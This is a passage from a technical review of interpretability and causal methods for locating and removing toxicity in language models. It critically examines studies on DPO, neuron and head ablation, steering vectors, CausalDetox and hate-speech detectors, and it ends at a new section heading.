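When Vig and colleagues changed the neurons of a small GPT-2 one at a time, the indirect effects added up to 4.0, but changing all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. They conclude that the neurons amplify one another, but much of the gap could arise because the effects are measured as changes in a ratio. Ten neurons that each multiply the ratio by 1.6 have separate effects of 0.6, which add up to 6, and a joint effect of about 109, even if none of them influences another. For attention heads, the separate effects added up to nearly the joint effect, and changing 10 of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing them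 all.

### Choosing the prompts and the activations

A researcher can run a language model on one prompt while overwriting some of its activations with the values they would have had on another. The medical equivalent would be a patient who takes the drug but uses only as much aspirin as they would have used without it, which nobody can observe. Overwriting activations also rules out confounding, but the choice of prompts remains a concern.

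Replacing "nurse" with "man", for example, changes the gender but also removes the occupation, so a head that only passes on information about occupation could look like a source of gender bias. For toxicity, the two prompts need to make the same claim. Otherwise, a head that carries the writer's opinion could look like a source of abuse.

Patching can also mislead by putting the model into a state it would never reach by itself, such as processing an abusive prompt while some heads have the activations they would have for a civil one. Setting activations to zero can be worse, since zero may be far from a neuron's usual value. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) took MPT-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and zeroed every neuron whose activity distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences better than chance. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.98 to over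 1,000. We can learn little from the output of such a broken model about how the intact one produces abuse.

A control can show whether an intervention does more than damage the model generally. When Suau and colleagues weakened random neurons, perplexity got worse but toxicity hardly changed. Weakening a limited number of the selected neurons by half reduced toxicity by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity by only 0.92, so those neurons are involved in toxic output.

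### What preference training changes

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to prefer civil texts to toxic ones. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) investigated whether DPO removes the parts of GPT-2 medium that produce toxic text. Each neuron in this model adds a fixed vector, called its value vector, to the model's running vector in proportion to the neuron's activation. Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's last layer, with 94% accuracy. They then chose neurons by correlation, looking for the value vectors most similar to the direction the classifier had learned.

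Some of these vectors make swearwords more likely. Others do the same for "delusional" and "hypocritical", or for sexual vocabulary, so suppressing them would also remove some criticism and some discussion of sex.

Lee and colleagues then subtracted a vector from the model's last layer. Subtracting one of the most toxic value vectors lowered the Perspective score on especially provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the classifier's direction lowered it to 0.245. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to between 23 and 24 in both cases. F1, which here measures the overlap between the model's words and the real continuation of a Wikipedia sentence, stayed at about 0.193.

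This is weaker evidence about the neuron than it seems. The neuron is in layer 19, but the experiment subtracts the vector at the last layer, whether or not the neuron was active. Since the vector raises the scores of swearwords, subtracting it lowers those scores directly, much like a soft ban on those words. The experiment confirms which words the vector promotes, but not how much toxicity the neuron normally causes.

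The DPO training data consisted of 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, one written normally by GPT-2 and the other steered towards toxicity. Training on these pairs reduced the toxicity score to 0.208, with a perplexity of 23.3 and an F1 of 0.195. The weights barely changed, and every parameter vector, including the toxic value vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original.

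DPO made the toxic neurons respond less strongly. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together moved the running vector away from the region that activates those neurons. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the ability to produce toxic text rather than removing it. To demonstrate this, they multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten, which returned toxicity to 0.458 without changing perplexity or F1.

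The toxic neurons are still there after DPO, but they respond more weakly. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether this weaker response explains the drop in toxicity. In mediation terms, DPO is the treatment and the toxic neurons are the mediator. In each original model, they set the 256 neurons most similar to a toxicity classifier to their average activations after DPO. If these neurons accounted for the whole effect, the patched model would be as low in toxicity as the DPO-trained one. The table gives Detoxify scores.

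| Model | Original | 256 toxic neurons patched | After DPO | Share of DPO's effect explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

Even in GPT-2 medium, about three quarters of the effect occurs through other paths. This is compatible with the experiment on seven neurons, because strongly amplifying those neurons can outweigh a change elsewhere in the model. The experiment shows that the neurons can produce toxicity, but it doesn't show that DPO worked mainly by suppressing them. It would help to know how the same amplification affects the original GPT-2, but Lee and colleagues' table doesn't include this.

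Yang and colleagues found that DPO slightly changes the activations of all the neurons in the feed-forward blocks. They focused on the neurons that contributed less to toxicity after training. Among these, activations fell in neurons whose value vectors point towards toxicity and rose in those whose vectors point away from it. Patching all of these neurons together reproduced at least 85% of DPO's effect in every model, and in GPT-2 and Mistral it reduced toxicity more than DPO did.

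However, this set contains more than half of all feed-forward neurons, about 239,000 in Llama, and includes a neuron only if DPO moved it in the right direction. The result is good evidence that the effect is distributed, but it doesn't identify a separate toxicity mechanism that could be removed.

Whether DPO or patching has worse side effects depends on the measure. DPO raised perplexity from 7.0 to 14.7 in Llama and from 5.8 to 7.5 in Mistral (converted from the logarithms in the paper), but hardly changed F1. Patching the larger set of neurons left perplexity almost unchanged but lowered F1 by 5% to 12%.

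Yang and colleagues also designed an edit that needs no preference training. It changes the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in the direction that should reduce toxicity. In Llama, the edit matched DPO's toxicity score of 0.241 with almost no change in perplexity, but it lowered F1 from 0.225 to 0.196, while DPO lowered it only to 0.221. In GPT-2, all six published versions left log perplexity at 3.08 but lowered F1 by 5% to 9%, so perplexity seems to be a poor measure of the damage.

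A cruder version of the edit took its toxicity direction from five swearwords and five friendly words, such as "hello" and "thanks". With the same settings, it lowered the toxicity score to between 0.24 and 0.32. This suggests that much of the measured improvement comes from less swearing.

### Weakening neurons, features and heads

Other researchers have also chosen components by their correlation with toxic text and then tested them by intervention. Suau and colleagues recorded each neuron's peak activation on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments. They scored the neuron by its AUROC, the probability that a random toxic comment activates it more than a random non-toxic one. Their method, AurA, multiplies the output of every neuron that scores above 0.5 by

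1 − 2 × (AUROC − 0.5).

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 therefore keeps half of its output, and one that separates the comments perfectly is switched off. The table shows some of the results on RealToxicityPrompts, where a RoBERTa classifier scored toxicity. The last column is the average score on five tests of common sense and knowledge.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Test score |
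|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 → 0.289 | 29.1 → 28.1 | 38.9% → 38.9% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 → 0.180 | 9.0 → 9.5 | 50.4% → 48.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 → 0.218 | 6.0 → 8.0 | 53.1% → 52.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 → 0.173 | 6.2 → 7.0 | 57.2% → 57.2% |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 → 0.243 | 7.4 → 7.6 | 57.1% → 56.9% |

AurA cut toxicity roughly in half in the best cases, with a small drop in performance on these measures. But the scores are based on comments from Wikipedia discussions. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko found that toxic and normal comments in such a collection differ greatly in topic, so some of the weakened neurons may respond to subjects common in abuse. Testing the model on Wikipedia articles and common-sense questions would not show whether it had lost ability on those subjects.

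In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into learned directions called features. They fed GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B profane and derogatory terms, identified the most active features, and discarded irrelevant ones by hand. This method too selects features by correlation, and it favours features for explicit language over features for stereotypes.

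Ablation removes a feature's contribution by setting the feature to zero. It lowered the Detoxify score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. Steering, the second intervention, subtracts the feature's direction from every token, at up to 2.5 times the largest recorded activation. It brought toxicity close to zero in GPT-2 and to 0.11 in Gemma.

Ablation gives better evidence than steering of where toxicity comes from. A feature's activation in these autoencoders can't be negative, so ablating an inactive feature changes nothing, while steering subtracts the feature's direction whether or not it is active. Steering's extra reduction in toxicity therefore comes from pushing the model away from toxic language rather than from removing what the feature contributed. Goyal and colleagues also steered with several features separately and reported the one that reduced toxicity most,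 which makes the best result look somewhat better than it would in a fresh test.

In GPT-2, nearly all outputs were incoherent at steering strengths of 1.5 and above, according to a language model that graded 250 of them. Gemma's fluency stayed about the same in most conditions. At a strength of 2.5, accuracy on standard benchmarks hardly changed for either model. The largest drop was about 6%, for GPT-2 on a set of yes-or-no questions. A model can evidently keep its benchmark scores after it stops writing coherently. GPT-2 Small probably does little better than chance on several of these benchmarks, so its scores would have little room to fall.

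The most recent evidence on attention heads comes from Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*. They trained small decoders, called lenses, that predict the next word from a component's activation. They counted the toxic words among each head's 50 most probable predictions on 200 toxic prompts. In Llama-3-8B, the top five heads accounted for 35% of the toxic words.

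Switching off the 15 highest-ranked heads reduced toxicity by 16.7% and raised perplexity from 9.66 to 9.88, while switching off 15 random heads increased toxicity by about 5% on average. A second method subtracted a direction built from the output vectors of toxic words in the layers that contain the selected heads. This reduced toxicity by 17.6% but raised perplexity to 11.8.

However, the ranking seems fragile. Two other trained lenses picked the same head as the most toxic, but switching off their top 15 heads changed toxicity by less than 1%. These were single runs on 100 prompts, so some of the difference may be noise. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the top five heads accounted for only 10% of the toxic words, and switching off the selected heads worked no better than switching off random ones. That test used 40 prompts, too few to rule out a modest effect.

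### Does locating toxicity show where to remove it?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the intuitive assumption that we should change a model's behaviour by editing the component responsible for it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject of a sentence such as "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activations of a few feed-forward layers at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability this recovered. Separately, they edited the weights of different layers to make the model give a false answer.

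The layers where restoring activations helped most were not reliably the best layers to edit. At layer 6, where such edits are usually made, the correlation between how much restoration helped and how well the edit worked was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the localisation results raised this only to 94.8%.

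There was little variation to explain, because the edits achieved at least 96% of the possible change on average in every tested layer except the last. A fact that passes through many layers can be overwritten in any of them, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the model stored the fact in the edited layer.

Inserting a false fact is not much like detoxification, but Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing tasks, including erasing a fact, which is closer. Localisation was clearly related to editing success only in a task designed to resemble the localisation procedure, and even there the choice of layer predicted success much better.

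Removing a component with a large indirect effect may also fail to reduce toxicity, if other components compensate for its loss. Suppose, in another invented case, that either of two heads is enough to raise the probability of a toxic continuation from 0.10 to 0.50. Patching either head into the civil run raises the probability by 0.40, so each appears to account for the whole effect. Switching off only one head in the abusive run changes nothing, because the other keeps the probability at 0.50, so lowering it requires switching off both. Toxicity scores from ablation experiments can't distinguish a component that others replace from one that never mattered, unless researchers also remove components in combination.

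Pettyjohn and colleagues provide the closest test of whether the sites where toxicity is detected are also the best places to remove it. They extended their search beyond heads to six kinds of site in Llama-3-8B, including the inputs and outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks. They ranked the sites by how much toxic language the lenses detected there, and also by how much toxicity fell when they subtracted a toxic direction. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.43. Intervening at the outputs of feed-forward blocks reduced toxicity the most, by 34%, even though the lenses detected the least toxic language there. They detected much more at the inputs to the same blocks, but intervening there made the model more toxic.

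With only six kinds of site to rank, a correlation this negative would occur by chance about one time in five. The result therefore shows only that detection failed to find the right sites in this model, not that it tends to pick the wrong ones. The test is also only partly equivalent to the one on facts, because the lenses show which words an activation suggests rather than how much of the effect passes through it. A closer equivalent would rank components by their indirect effects on well-matched pairs of prompts, then remove each one and compare the results.

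The best place to intervene also varied between models. Subtracting the toxic direction from the inputs to attention worked best in GPT-2, where it removed 2.2 times as much toxicity as intervening on selected heads, but it had almost no effect in Llama-3-8B.

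## Can a causal criterion find or build a separate toxicity representation?

Mediation analysis tests components by changing them. Another approach is to define what a toxicity representation would have to do, then search a model for parts that do it or train the model until some parts do. CausalDetox, the main attempt for language models, finds attention heads that researchers can steer to make output less toxic, and chooses them somewhat better than an ordinary classifier does. But its causal score is close to a measure of how well a head predicts the toxicity label, and the steered models get worse at arithmetic.

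### Necessary and sufficient features

The criterion comes from Wang and Jordan, who want a feature to be both sufficient and necessary for a label. A political topic may predict toxicity, but adding politics to a civil comment doesn't make it toxic, so the topic is not sufficient. The feature "contains an insult and an exclamation mark" is not necessary, because a comment that loses only its exclamation mark is still toxic. They measure the two properties, and their combination, as probabilities:

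- probability of necessity (PN): among toxic comments with the feature, the share that would not be toxic without it;
- probability of sufficiency (PS): among non-toxic comments without the feature, the share that would be toxic with it;
- probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS): among all comments, the share that would be toxic with the feature and non-toxic without it.

All three are counterfactual, so even a perfect experiment may not determine them. Suppose that 90% of comments would be toxic if they contained an insult, and 20% would be toxic if they didn't. The difference of 70 percentage points is the share that only the insult makes toxic, minus any share that would be toxic only without it. PNS is therefore at least 0.70, and exactly 0.70 if removing an insult never makes a comment toxic. It can't exceed 0.80, because only 80% of comments would be non-toxic without an insult.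 Wang and Jordan use the lower bound:

PNS ≥ P(toxic | do(feature present)) − P(toxic | do(feature absent)).

To estimate this bound without an experiment, they assume that a hidden common cause C, such as a text's subject and style, makes the parts of the text vary together. The bound is then identifiable under three conditions. The data must determine C almost exactly. Every value of the feature must remain possible whatever C is (positivity again). The feature must also depend on few enough parts of the data that all combinations of those parts can occur.

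The first two conditions conflict because a feature that helps to reveal C can't vary freely once C is fixed. Wang and Jordan therefore penalise any feature that C predicts too well by adding log(1 − R²) to the training objective, where R² is the share of the feature's variance that C explains. If a real cause and a misleading clue always occur together, their method selects neither.

In one test, Wang and Jordan planted the words "as", "also", "am" and "an" in positive reviews. Logistic regression ranked these among the most informative words and lost accuracy when the words were no longer planted. Their causal method picked words relevant to the rating, and its accuracy stayed stable. However, the method can be less accurate on ordinary data. On Kindle reviews, logistic regression scored 85.0% on ordinary test data and 46.8% on edited counterfactual versions, while the causal method scored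 61.8% and 57.2%.

Wang and Jordan also propose a way to build separate coordinates without labels. If two factors don't cause each other and every combination of their values can occur, their possible values fill a rectangle. A rotation that mixed the factors would slant the rectangle's edges, so the mixing could be detected. It went unnoticed with normal distributions because they have no edges. For toxicity, every claim would have to occur at every level of toxicity. But a claim that is itself an insult has no civil version, so part of the rectangle would be missing.

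### How CausalDetox works

Wang and colleagues apply the PNS bound to attention heads. The models they tested typically have 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences, and record the output vector z of every head.
2. Train the autoencoder described earlier on these outputs. Its 32-number code c stands in for the prompt's context.
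3. For each head, fit a linear regression that predicts the toxicity label from z and c: label = β₀ + β·z + γ·c + noise, where the noise has variance σ².
4. Compute the head's score from the fitted regression.
5. Select the K heads with the highest scores.
6. Steer these heads while the model writes, or fine-tune them.

For sentence i, let hᵢ = β·(zᵢ − mean of z) be the head's contribution to the predicted label, and kᵢ = γ·(cᵢ − mean of c) the contribution of the context. The score in step 4 is

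(1/(2σ²)) × the sum over sentences of (hᵢ² + 2hᵢkᵢ).

Wang and Jordan derived this expression to approximate the logarithm of the PNS bound up to a constant. Without the constant, the expression can be a large positive number. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the expression can only be used to rank heads.

The simplest intervention is a global steering vector. For each selected head, the researchers average the difference between its outputs on the non-toxic and toxic members of each pair. They multiply this average by a strength of 5 and by the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and add the result to the head's output throughout generation. The local version computes a new vector for each prompt from the pairs most similar to it. Fine-tuning instead changes the weights of the selected heads to raise their scores.

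### What the score rewards

Suppose first that the context code contributes nothing to the prediction. With n sentences, the score then simplifies to

(n/2) × R²/(1 − R²),

where R² is the share of the variation in the label that the head explains. The score rises whenever R² rises, so ranking heads by "causal" score is the same as ranking them by how well they fit the label in a regression. The standard alternative, which Wang and colleagues use as their baseline, trains a linear classifier called a probe on each head and ranks heads by accuracy. The two rankings can differ, but both reward heads that predict the label.

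Any causal advantage must therefore come from the context code, but the term 2hᵢkᵢ can make the score favour heads that are more entangled with topic and style. For example, two heads might have regressions that leave the same unexplained variance. The first head's contribution has a variance of 0.05 and is unrelated to the context's contribution. The second head's contribution has a variance of 0.03 and a covariance of 0.02 with the context's contribution. The first head scores in proportion to 0.05 and the second in proportion to 0.03 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.07, so the second ranks higher. Wang and Jordan's R² penalty would discourage choosing the second head, but Wang and colleagues do not mention using it.

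Nor does a high score show that a head affects what the model writes, as we saw when comparing causal graphs.

### Inferring a hidden cause from the heads

Wang and colleagues' use of the autoencoder depends on the idea that several observed causes can reveal the hidden confounder behind them. Statisticians have disputed this idea, though Wang and colleagues do not claim full causal identification.

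*On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (D'Amour, 2019) gives a linear example in which a hidden variable influences both the causes and the outcome. The data do not determine the scale of the hidden variable, even when more causes are added, and different scales imply different causal effects. In the paper's numerical illustration, effects with the wrong sign and effects nearly twice the true size fit the data exactly as well as the true effects.

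He then shows that a unique model of the hidden variable would not be enough. If the causes leave some doubt about the hidden variable, the data do not determine how it relates to the outcome. If the causes reveal it completely, each value of the hidden variable occurs only with its own set of cause values, and positivity fails. In an example with six yes-or-no causes, the range of effects compatible with the data can be almost 0.7 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. Assuming a linear relationship may produce a single answer, but the part of the assumption that determines that answer can't be checked against the data.

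This objection applies when c stands for a confounder of the heads and the toxicity label, as in CausalDetox. Wang and Jordan's original setting has no confounder of object and label, so the objection does not apply to it directly.

Estimating the effects of single heads can be partly defended. *Multiple Causes* (2019) argues that some causes can act as proxies for the hidden variable when researchers estimate the effects of others. In a language model, a thousand heads could indicate the topic while the head under study still varied. D'Amour also recommends proxies, but his must either have no causal effect on the outcome or have none on the causes. *Comment* (2019), a critic's reflections on the same approach, considers it more promising for mapping the range of possible effects than for estimating a single one.

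The defence requires the code c to be based on many heads, but Wang and colleagues describe the autoencoder's input in two ways. In one passage it is the joined outputs of all heads, and in another it appears to be the output of the head under study. In the second case, c would only summarise z and could not represent anything the other heads have in common.

### Testing the heads instead

Researchers could measure a head's PNS directly in a language model by running each prompt twice with the same random numbers, once with the head's output from an abusive run and once with its output from a matching civil run. The head's PNS on those prompts would be the share for which the model's response is toxic in the first case but not in the second. This calculation needs no regression or estimate of a hidden cause.

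Several recent studies of other behaviours test heads in this direct way. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) measures necessity by removing a head's output and sufficiency by patching that output into a control prompt. It removes heads one at a time, patches only the top 50, and keeps a head only if removing it hurts performance on the target task more than in three matched control conditions. The equivalent for toxicity would be to keep a head only if removing it reduces abuse more than it harms civil text on the same subject.

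*Characterize Then Distill* (2026) applies similar tests to a 1,600-head model that processes patients' notes. It warns that some heads will always rank highest, whether or not they matter. At points in the notes where there was nothing to decide, the procedure still classified 309 heads as having a positive effect and 282 as having a negative one. Even a plausible score can select heads that don't matter. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), masking the 100 heads that attended most to an image had an effect of −0.002, no different from masking random heads.

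Speed is the best reason to estimate first. Wang and colleagues report that PNS scoring takes about 6 seconds, compared with 27 seconds for training the probes. That is a 4.5-fold speedup, although they call it sevenfold. Both methods also need about an hour of GPU time to record the activations, so saving 21 seconds hardly matters. A fast score is most useful for choosing which heads to patch.

### Steering results

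Wang and colleagues calculated the scores and vectors on half of the pairs, tested on the other half, swapped the halves and averaged the results. The table shows Detoxify scores on prompts derived from ToxiGen, together with accuracy on GSM8K, the set of arithmetic word problems, before and after steering the PNS heads.

| Model | No intervention | Probe-selected heads | PNS heads | GSM8K with PNS heads |
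|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.250 | 0.208 | 0.183 | 51.4% → 46.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.178 | 0.164 | 0.139 | 46.0% → 40.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.159 | 0.133 | 0.121 | 64.3% → 59.7% |
| Qwen-7B | 0.256 | 0.173 | 0.152 | 75.0% → 71.5% |

Steering the PNS heads reduced toxicity by 22% to 40%. The improvement over probes is smaller and less certain for any one model. For Vicuna, the gap is 0.025, while the probe result has a reported spread of ±0.066. But the PNS heads had the lower score in all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets, by 0.025 on average, which is unlikely to be luck.

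Wang and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method reduces toxicity by up to 5.34% more than the baselines. This figure comes from the largest of the 12 gaps, for Qwen on ParaDetox, where the toxicity score was 0.4345 with probe heads and 0.3811 with PNS heads. The 5.34% is the absolute difference between these scores, 0.0534 on Detoxify's scale from 0 to 1. The PNS score is 12% lower than the probe score in relative terms.

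The method had little effect on the one larger model tested. Vicuna-13B's toxicity score was 0.2127 without intervention and between 0.2038 and 0.2151 with it, depending on the settings. The best setting reduced toxicity by only 4% and the worst increased it, though Wang and colleagues say the results confirm that the method generalises to larger models.

The effects on writing quality were mixed. For LLaMA, perplexity stayed at 13.0 with PNS heads but rose to 19.4 with probe heads. For Vicuna and Qwen, it rose slightly more with PNS heads than with probe heads. Fluency, as rated by a language model, fell for every model except LLaMA, though less with PNS heads than with probe heads.

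All four models got worse at arithmetic, losing between 5% and 12% of their original accuracy. (For Vicuna, the toxicity score is for 36 heads and the GSM8K score for 18, the largest number tested on arithmetic.) Some of these losses may be sampling error, but all four are in the same direction. Wang and colleagues conclude that the selected heads are largely disentangled from those used for reasoning. We can't tell whether the selection method is responsible for this separation, because they do not report GSM8K scores for probe-selected or random heads. A global vector also changes the heads' outputs on every prompt, including arithmetic problems with no toxic content, so it cannot meet the third condition for a clean separation.

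Human ratings agree with the automatic scores, but they add little evidence for PNS over probes. In the small blind test mentioned at the start, two of the paper's authors rated LLaMA's outputs for 60 prompts. The average toxicity was 0.240 without intervention, 0.203 with probe heads and 0.184 with PNS heads. With 120 ratings per method, the difference between probe and PNS heads is about two ratings. The averages are also puzzling. The ratings were yes or no, but an average of 0.240 would require 28.8 of 120 ratings to be "toxic". Some ratings may be missing, or the researchers may have combined them in a way they don't describe.

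### Are the heads necessary for toxic output?

Switching heads off is a better way than steering to test how much toxicity they normally produce. Wang and colleagues did this with the highest-ranked heads in LLaMA-3-8B.

| Heads switched off | Toxicity, PNS heads | Perplexity, PNS heads | Toxicity, probe heads | Perplexity, probe heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 13.0 | 0.250 | 13.0 |
| 6 | 0.233 | 12.9 | 0.244 | 19.0 |
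| 12 | 0.225 | 14.0 | 0.258 | 17.9 |
| 24 | 0.218 | 15.4 | 0.237 | 16.2 |
| 36 | 0.209 | 16.1 | 0.239 | 30.5 |

The best evidence for the PNS ranking is that toxicity fell steadily as more PNS heads were removed, whereas removing probe heads had little effect on toxicity and did more damage to the model. This removal experiment doesn't include random heads, so it doesn't show how much toxicity would fall after removing 36 heads chosen at random. In a separate steering experiment with local vectors, toxicity fell to 0.245 with random heads, 0.204 with probe heads and 0.173 with PNS heads.

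Even so, removing the 36 heads lowered the toxicity score by only 16% and raised perplexity by 24%. Evidently, either most toxic output doesn't depend on these heads or other components compensate for their removal, so the claim that they form a minimal set necessary and sufficient for toxicity is hard to accept. The researchers also didn't test sufficiency by copying the heads' toxic outputs into a civil run. Steering the same 36 heads lowered toxicity by 27%, so steering probably does more than cancel their contribution, as with sparse autoencoder features.

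The steering direction seems fairly general. A vector calculated from ToxiGen pairs reduced LLaMA's toxicity on ParaDetox from 0.475 to 0.363, compared with 0.364 for one calculated from ParaDetox itself. The ToxiGen pairs come from Vicuna and the ParaDetox pairs from human editors, so the direction can't merely reflect one rewriter's habits.

The published examples suggest that this direction changes more than tone. One unsteered output continues a prompt about illegal immigrants by saying they steal jobs and commit crimes, while the steered version says they seek better opportunities and contribute to the economy. In another example, a continuation demanding that wives obey their husbands becomes a defence of equality in marriage. Both steered outputs keep the subject but reverse the claim. That may be the best possible result when the claim itself is the insult, but it changes the content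 along with the toxicity. A third example comes closer to changing only the toxicity, replacing "You are such a piece of trash" with a statement that the person is behaving very poorly.

### Local vectors and shuffled pairs

A single global vector is the same for a racial stereotype and a personal insult. To build a local vector, Wang and colleagues find the k pairs whose representations are most similar to the prompt's and average the differences within them, giving more weight to closer matches. They then mix this local vector with the global one.

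With 36 heads and 256 neighbours, the local vector lowered LLaMA's toxicity on ToxiGen to 0.173, compared with 0.183 for the global vector, but perplexity rose from 13.0 to 14.8. Results at other settings make it doubtful that locality helps. Using only the 64 most similar pairs gave 0.236, worse than the global vector. The best mixture was three-quarters local and one-quarter global, but an equal mixture gave 0.211, also worse than the global vector alone. There is no obvious reason for toxicity to rise and fall like this as the proportions change, so the 0.01 gap between the local and global vectors may well be noise.

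To show that the pairing matters, the researchers shuffled the non-toxic sentences among the 256 pairs, so that each toxic sentence was paired with the wrong one. Toxicity returned to 0.248, almost the original 0.250. They conclude that the method works because the two sentences in each pair correspond in meaning.

However, their formula for this control is an unweighted average of differences, which shuffling cannot change. Suppose a head outputs 3 and 7 for two toxic sentences, and 1 and 5 for their civil partners. Both differences are −2, so the average is −2. If we swap the civil sentences, the differences become 5 − 3 = 2 and 1 − 7 = −6, and the average is still −2. The shuffled vector should therefore have been identical to the original and worked just as well.

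Similarity weights could explain the result. If the first pair has a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1, the correct pairs still give −2, but the swapped ones give 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−6) = 1.2, which has the opposite sign. The local method does use such weights, so the experiment may have used them even though the formula omits them. Shuffling would then have a large effect only if a few pairs had most of the weight. A coding error could also explain the result. Either way, the control is not evidence about the global vector, which is an unweighted average. Calculating that vector requires toxic and civil sentences with the same overall mix of content, and pairs are a convenient way to get that.

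### Training heads to represent toxicity

Fine-tuning aims to build a separate representation rather than find one. Wang and colleagues change the weights of the selected heads to maximise their PNS scores, with a penalty for departing too far from the original model's predictions. These are the results for LLaMA-3-8B on ToxiGen:

| Heads | Fine-tuned only | Steered only | Fine-tuned and steered |
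|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.220 | 0.238 | 0.201 |
| 36 | 0.231 | 0.183 | 0.169 |

Without any intervention, the score was 0.250. Wang and colleagues describe the fine-tuning as permanently unlearning toxicity, but the training objective does not require this. A higher score means that a head's output predicts the toxicity label better. In a plot of one head's activations, toxic and non-toxic sentences lay further apart after training. The rest of the model could use this clearer signal to continue toxic text more faithfully or to avoid it, and nothing in the objective favours avoiding it.

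Toxicity may have fallen because the new weights disrupted what the heads normally pass on to later layers, in which case fine-tuning would work like partly switching them off. The fall of 0.030 could also be noise, because it is smaller than the reported spread of the original score (±0.034). Fine-tuning random heads in the same way would help decide between these explanations, but the paper does not include this test or any GSM8K scores for the fine-tuned models.

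The results for combining fine-tuning with steering fit the theory better. If training concentrates information about toxicity in a few heads, a steering vector for those heads should contain less unrelated information and work better. The combination reduced toxicity more than steering alone for both numbers of heads, but with 18 heads perplexity was also higher, at 14.2 compared with 12.9.

### Separating hate from its target

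Hate-speech researchers have built separate representations into classifiers. *Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection* describes a detector called CATCH that tries to separate hatred from the group it targets. The targeted groups differ between platforms, so a detector that relies on the target may fail on a new platform.

CATCH encodes a post with RoBERTa and splits the result into two codes. The first is a set of continuous numbers meant to represent how hateful the post is. The second represents the post's target, such as race, religion or gender, and is trained on human labels. A decoder is trained to reconstruct the post from both codes, which discourages the loss of information, but the hate classifier receives only the first code. The training objective does not directly penalise information about the target in the hate code, so the design encourages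 separation but does not enforce it.

The researchers trained CATCH on one of four platforms at a time (Gab, Reddit, Twitter and YouTube) and tested it on all four. These are average macro F1 scores, calculated from their results:

| Detector | Same platform | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| PEACE, which uses sentiment and aggression as cues | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| CATCH | 0.81 | 0.66 |

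CATCH was the best of six detectors in 11 of the 12 transfers to another platform, but it was worse than HateBERT on every platform it was trained on. We would expect this if CATCH did not use clues that work only on the training platform. Veitch and colleagues' invariant classifiers showed a similar trade-off. CATCH's results are still weak evidence that the hate code contains no information about the target. A test for that would try to predict the target from the code.

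Target labels are expensive, so *Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection with Weakly Supervised Causal Disentanglement* proposes a detector, HATE-WATCH, that is meant to work without them. HATE-WATCH predicts the target of each post, gives more weight to confident predictions, and moves the codes of posts with the same predicted target closer together. The table shows macro F1 for detectors trained on either Gab or YouTube.

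| Source of target labels | Gab → Gab | Gab → YouTube | YouTube → YouTube | YouTube → Gab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (CATCH) | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| The detector's own guesses (HATE-WATCH) | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| None | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

The version with no target information did worst in every column, which is consistent with the proof that unlabelled data alone cannot separate hidden factors. HATE-WATCH came within 0.03 of the version with human labels. The researchers attribute the weaker results with GPT-4's labels to GPT-4 misidentifying 15% to 20% of the targets.

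Both detectors assume that the core of hate speech is the same whoever the target is. The HATE-WATCH paper defends this by pointing out that foul language against one group often works against another with little change. This is reasonable for general swearing, but many slurs and most stereotypes apply to a particular group. If the hate code contained nothing about the target, it would lose the information needed to recognise those slurs and stereotypes.

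*Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* argues that one or two hidden factors are too few to detect implicit hate. Its detector, CADET, separates more factors, including the writer's motivation. It uses orthogonality and adversarial training to keep them independent, a constraint that CATCH lacks. But independence is the wrong constraint if the true factors are correlated, as they would be if writers with hostile motives tended to choose particular targets.

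A detoxifier would have to keep the target code, change the hate code and generate a new text from the two. CATCH and HATE-WATCH already include a decoder that turns both codes back into text, but use it only for training. Decoding posts after changing the hate code would test the separation much more strictly than classifying them, because readers could see whether the new text still mentioned the same group and made the same claim.

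## How can a test show that only toxicity was removed?

A detoxified model may score lower for toxicity because its output has become more civil, or because it has stopped writing about people whom a classifier associates with abuse. To tell the two apart, researchers have to measure what else changed and collect enough data to rule out losses that would matter.

### Detoxified models and minority groups

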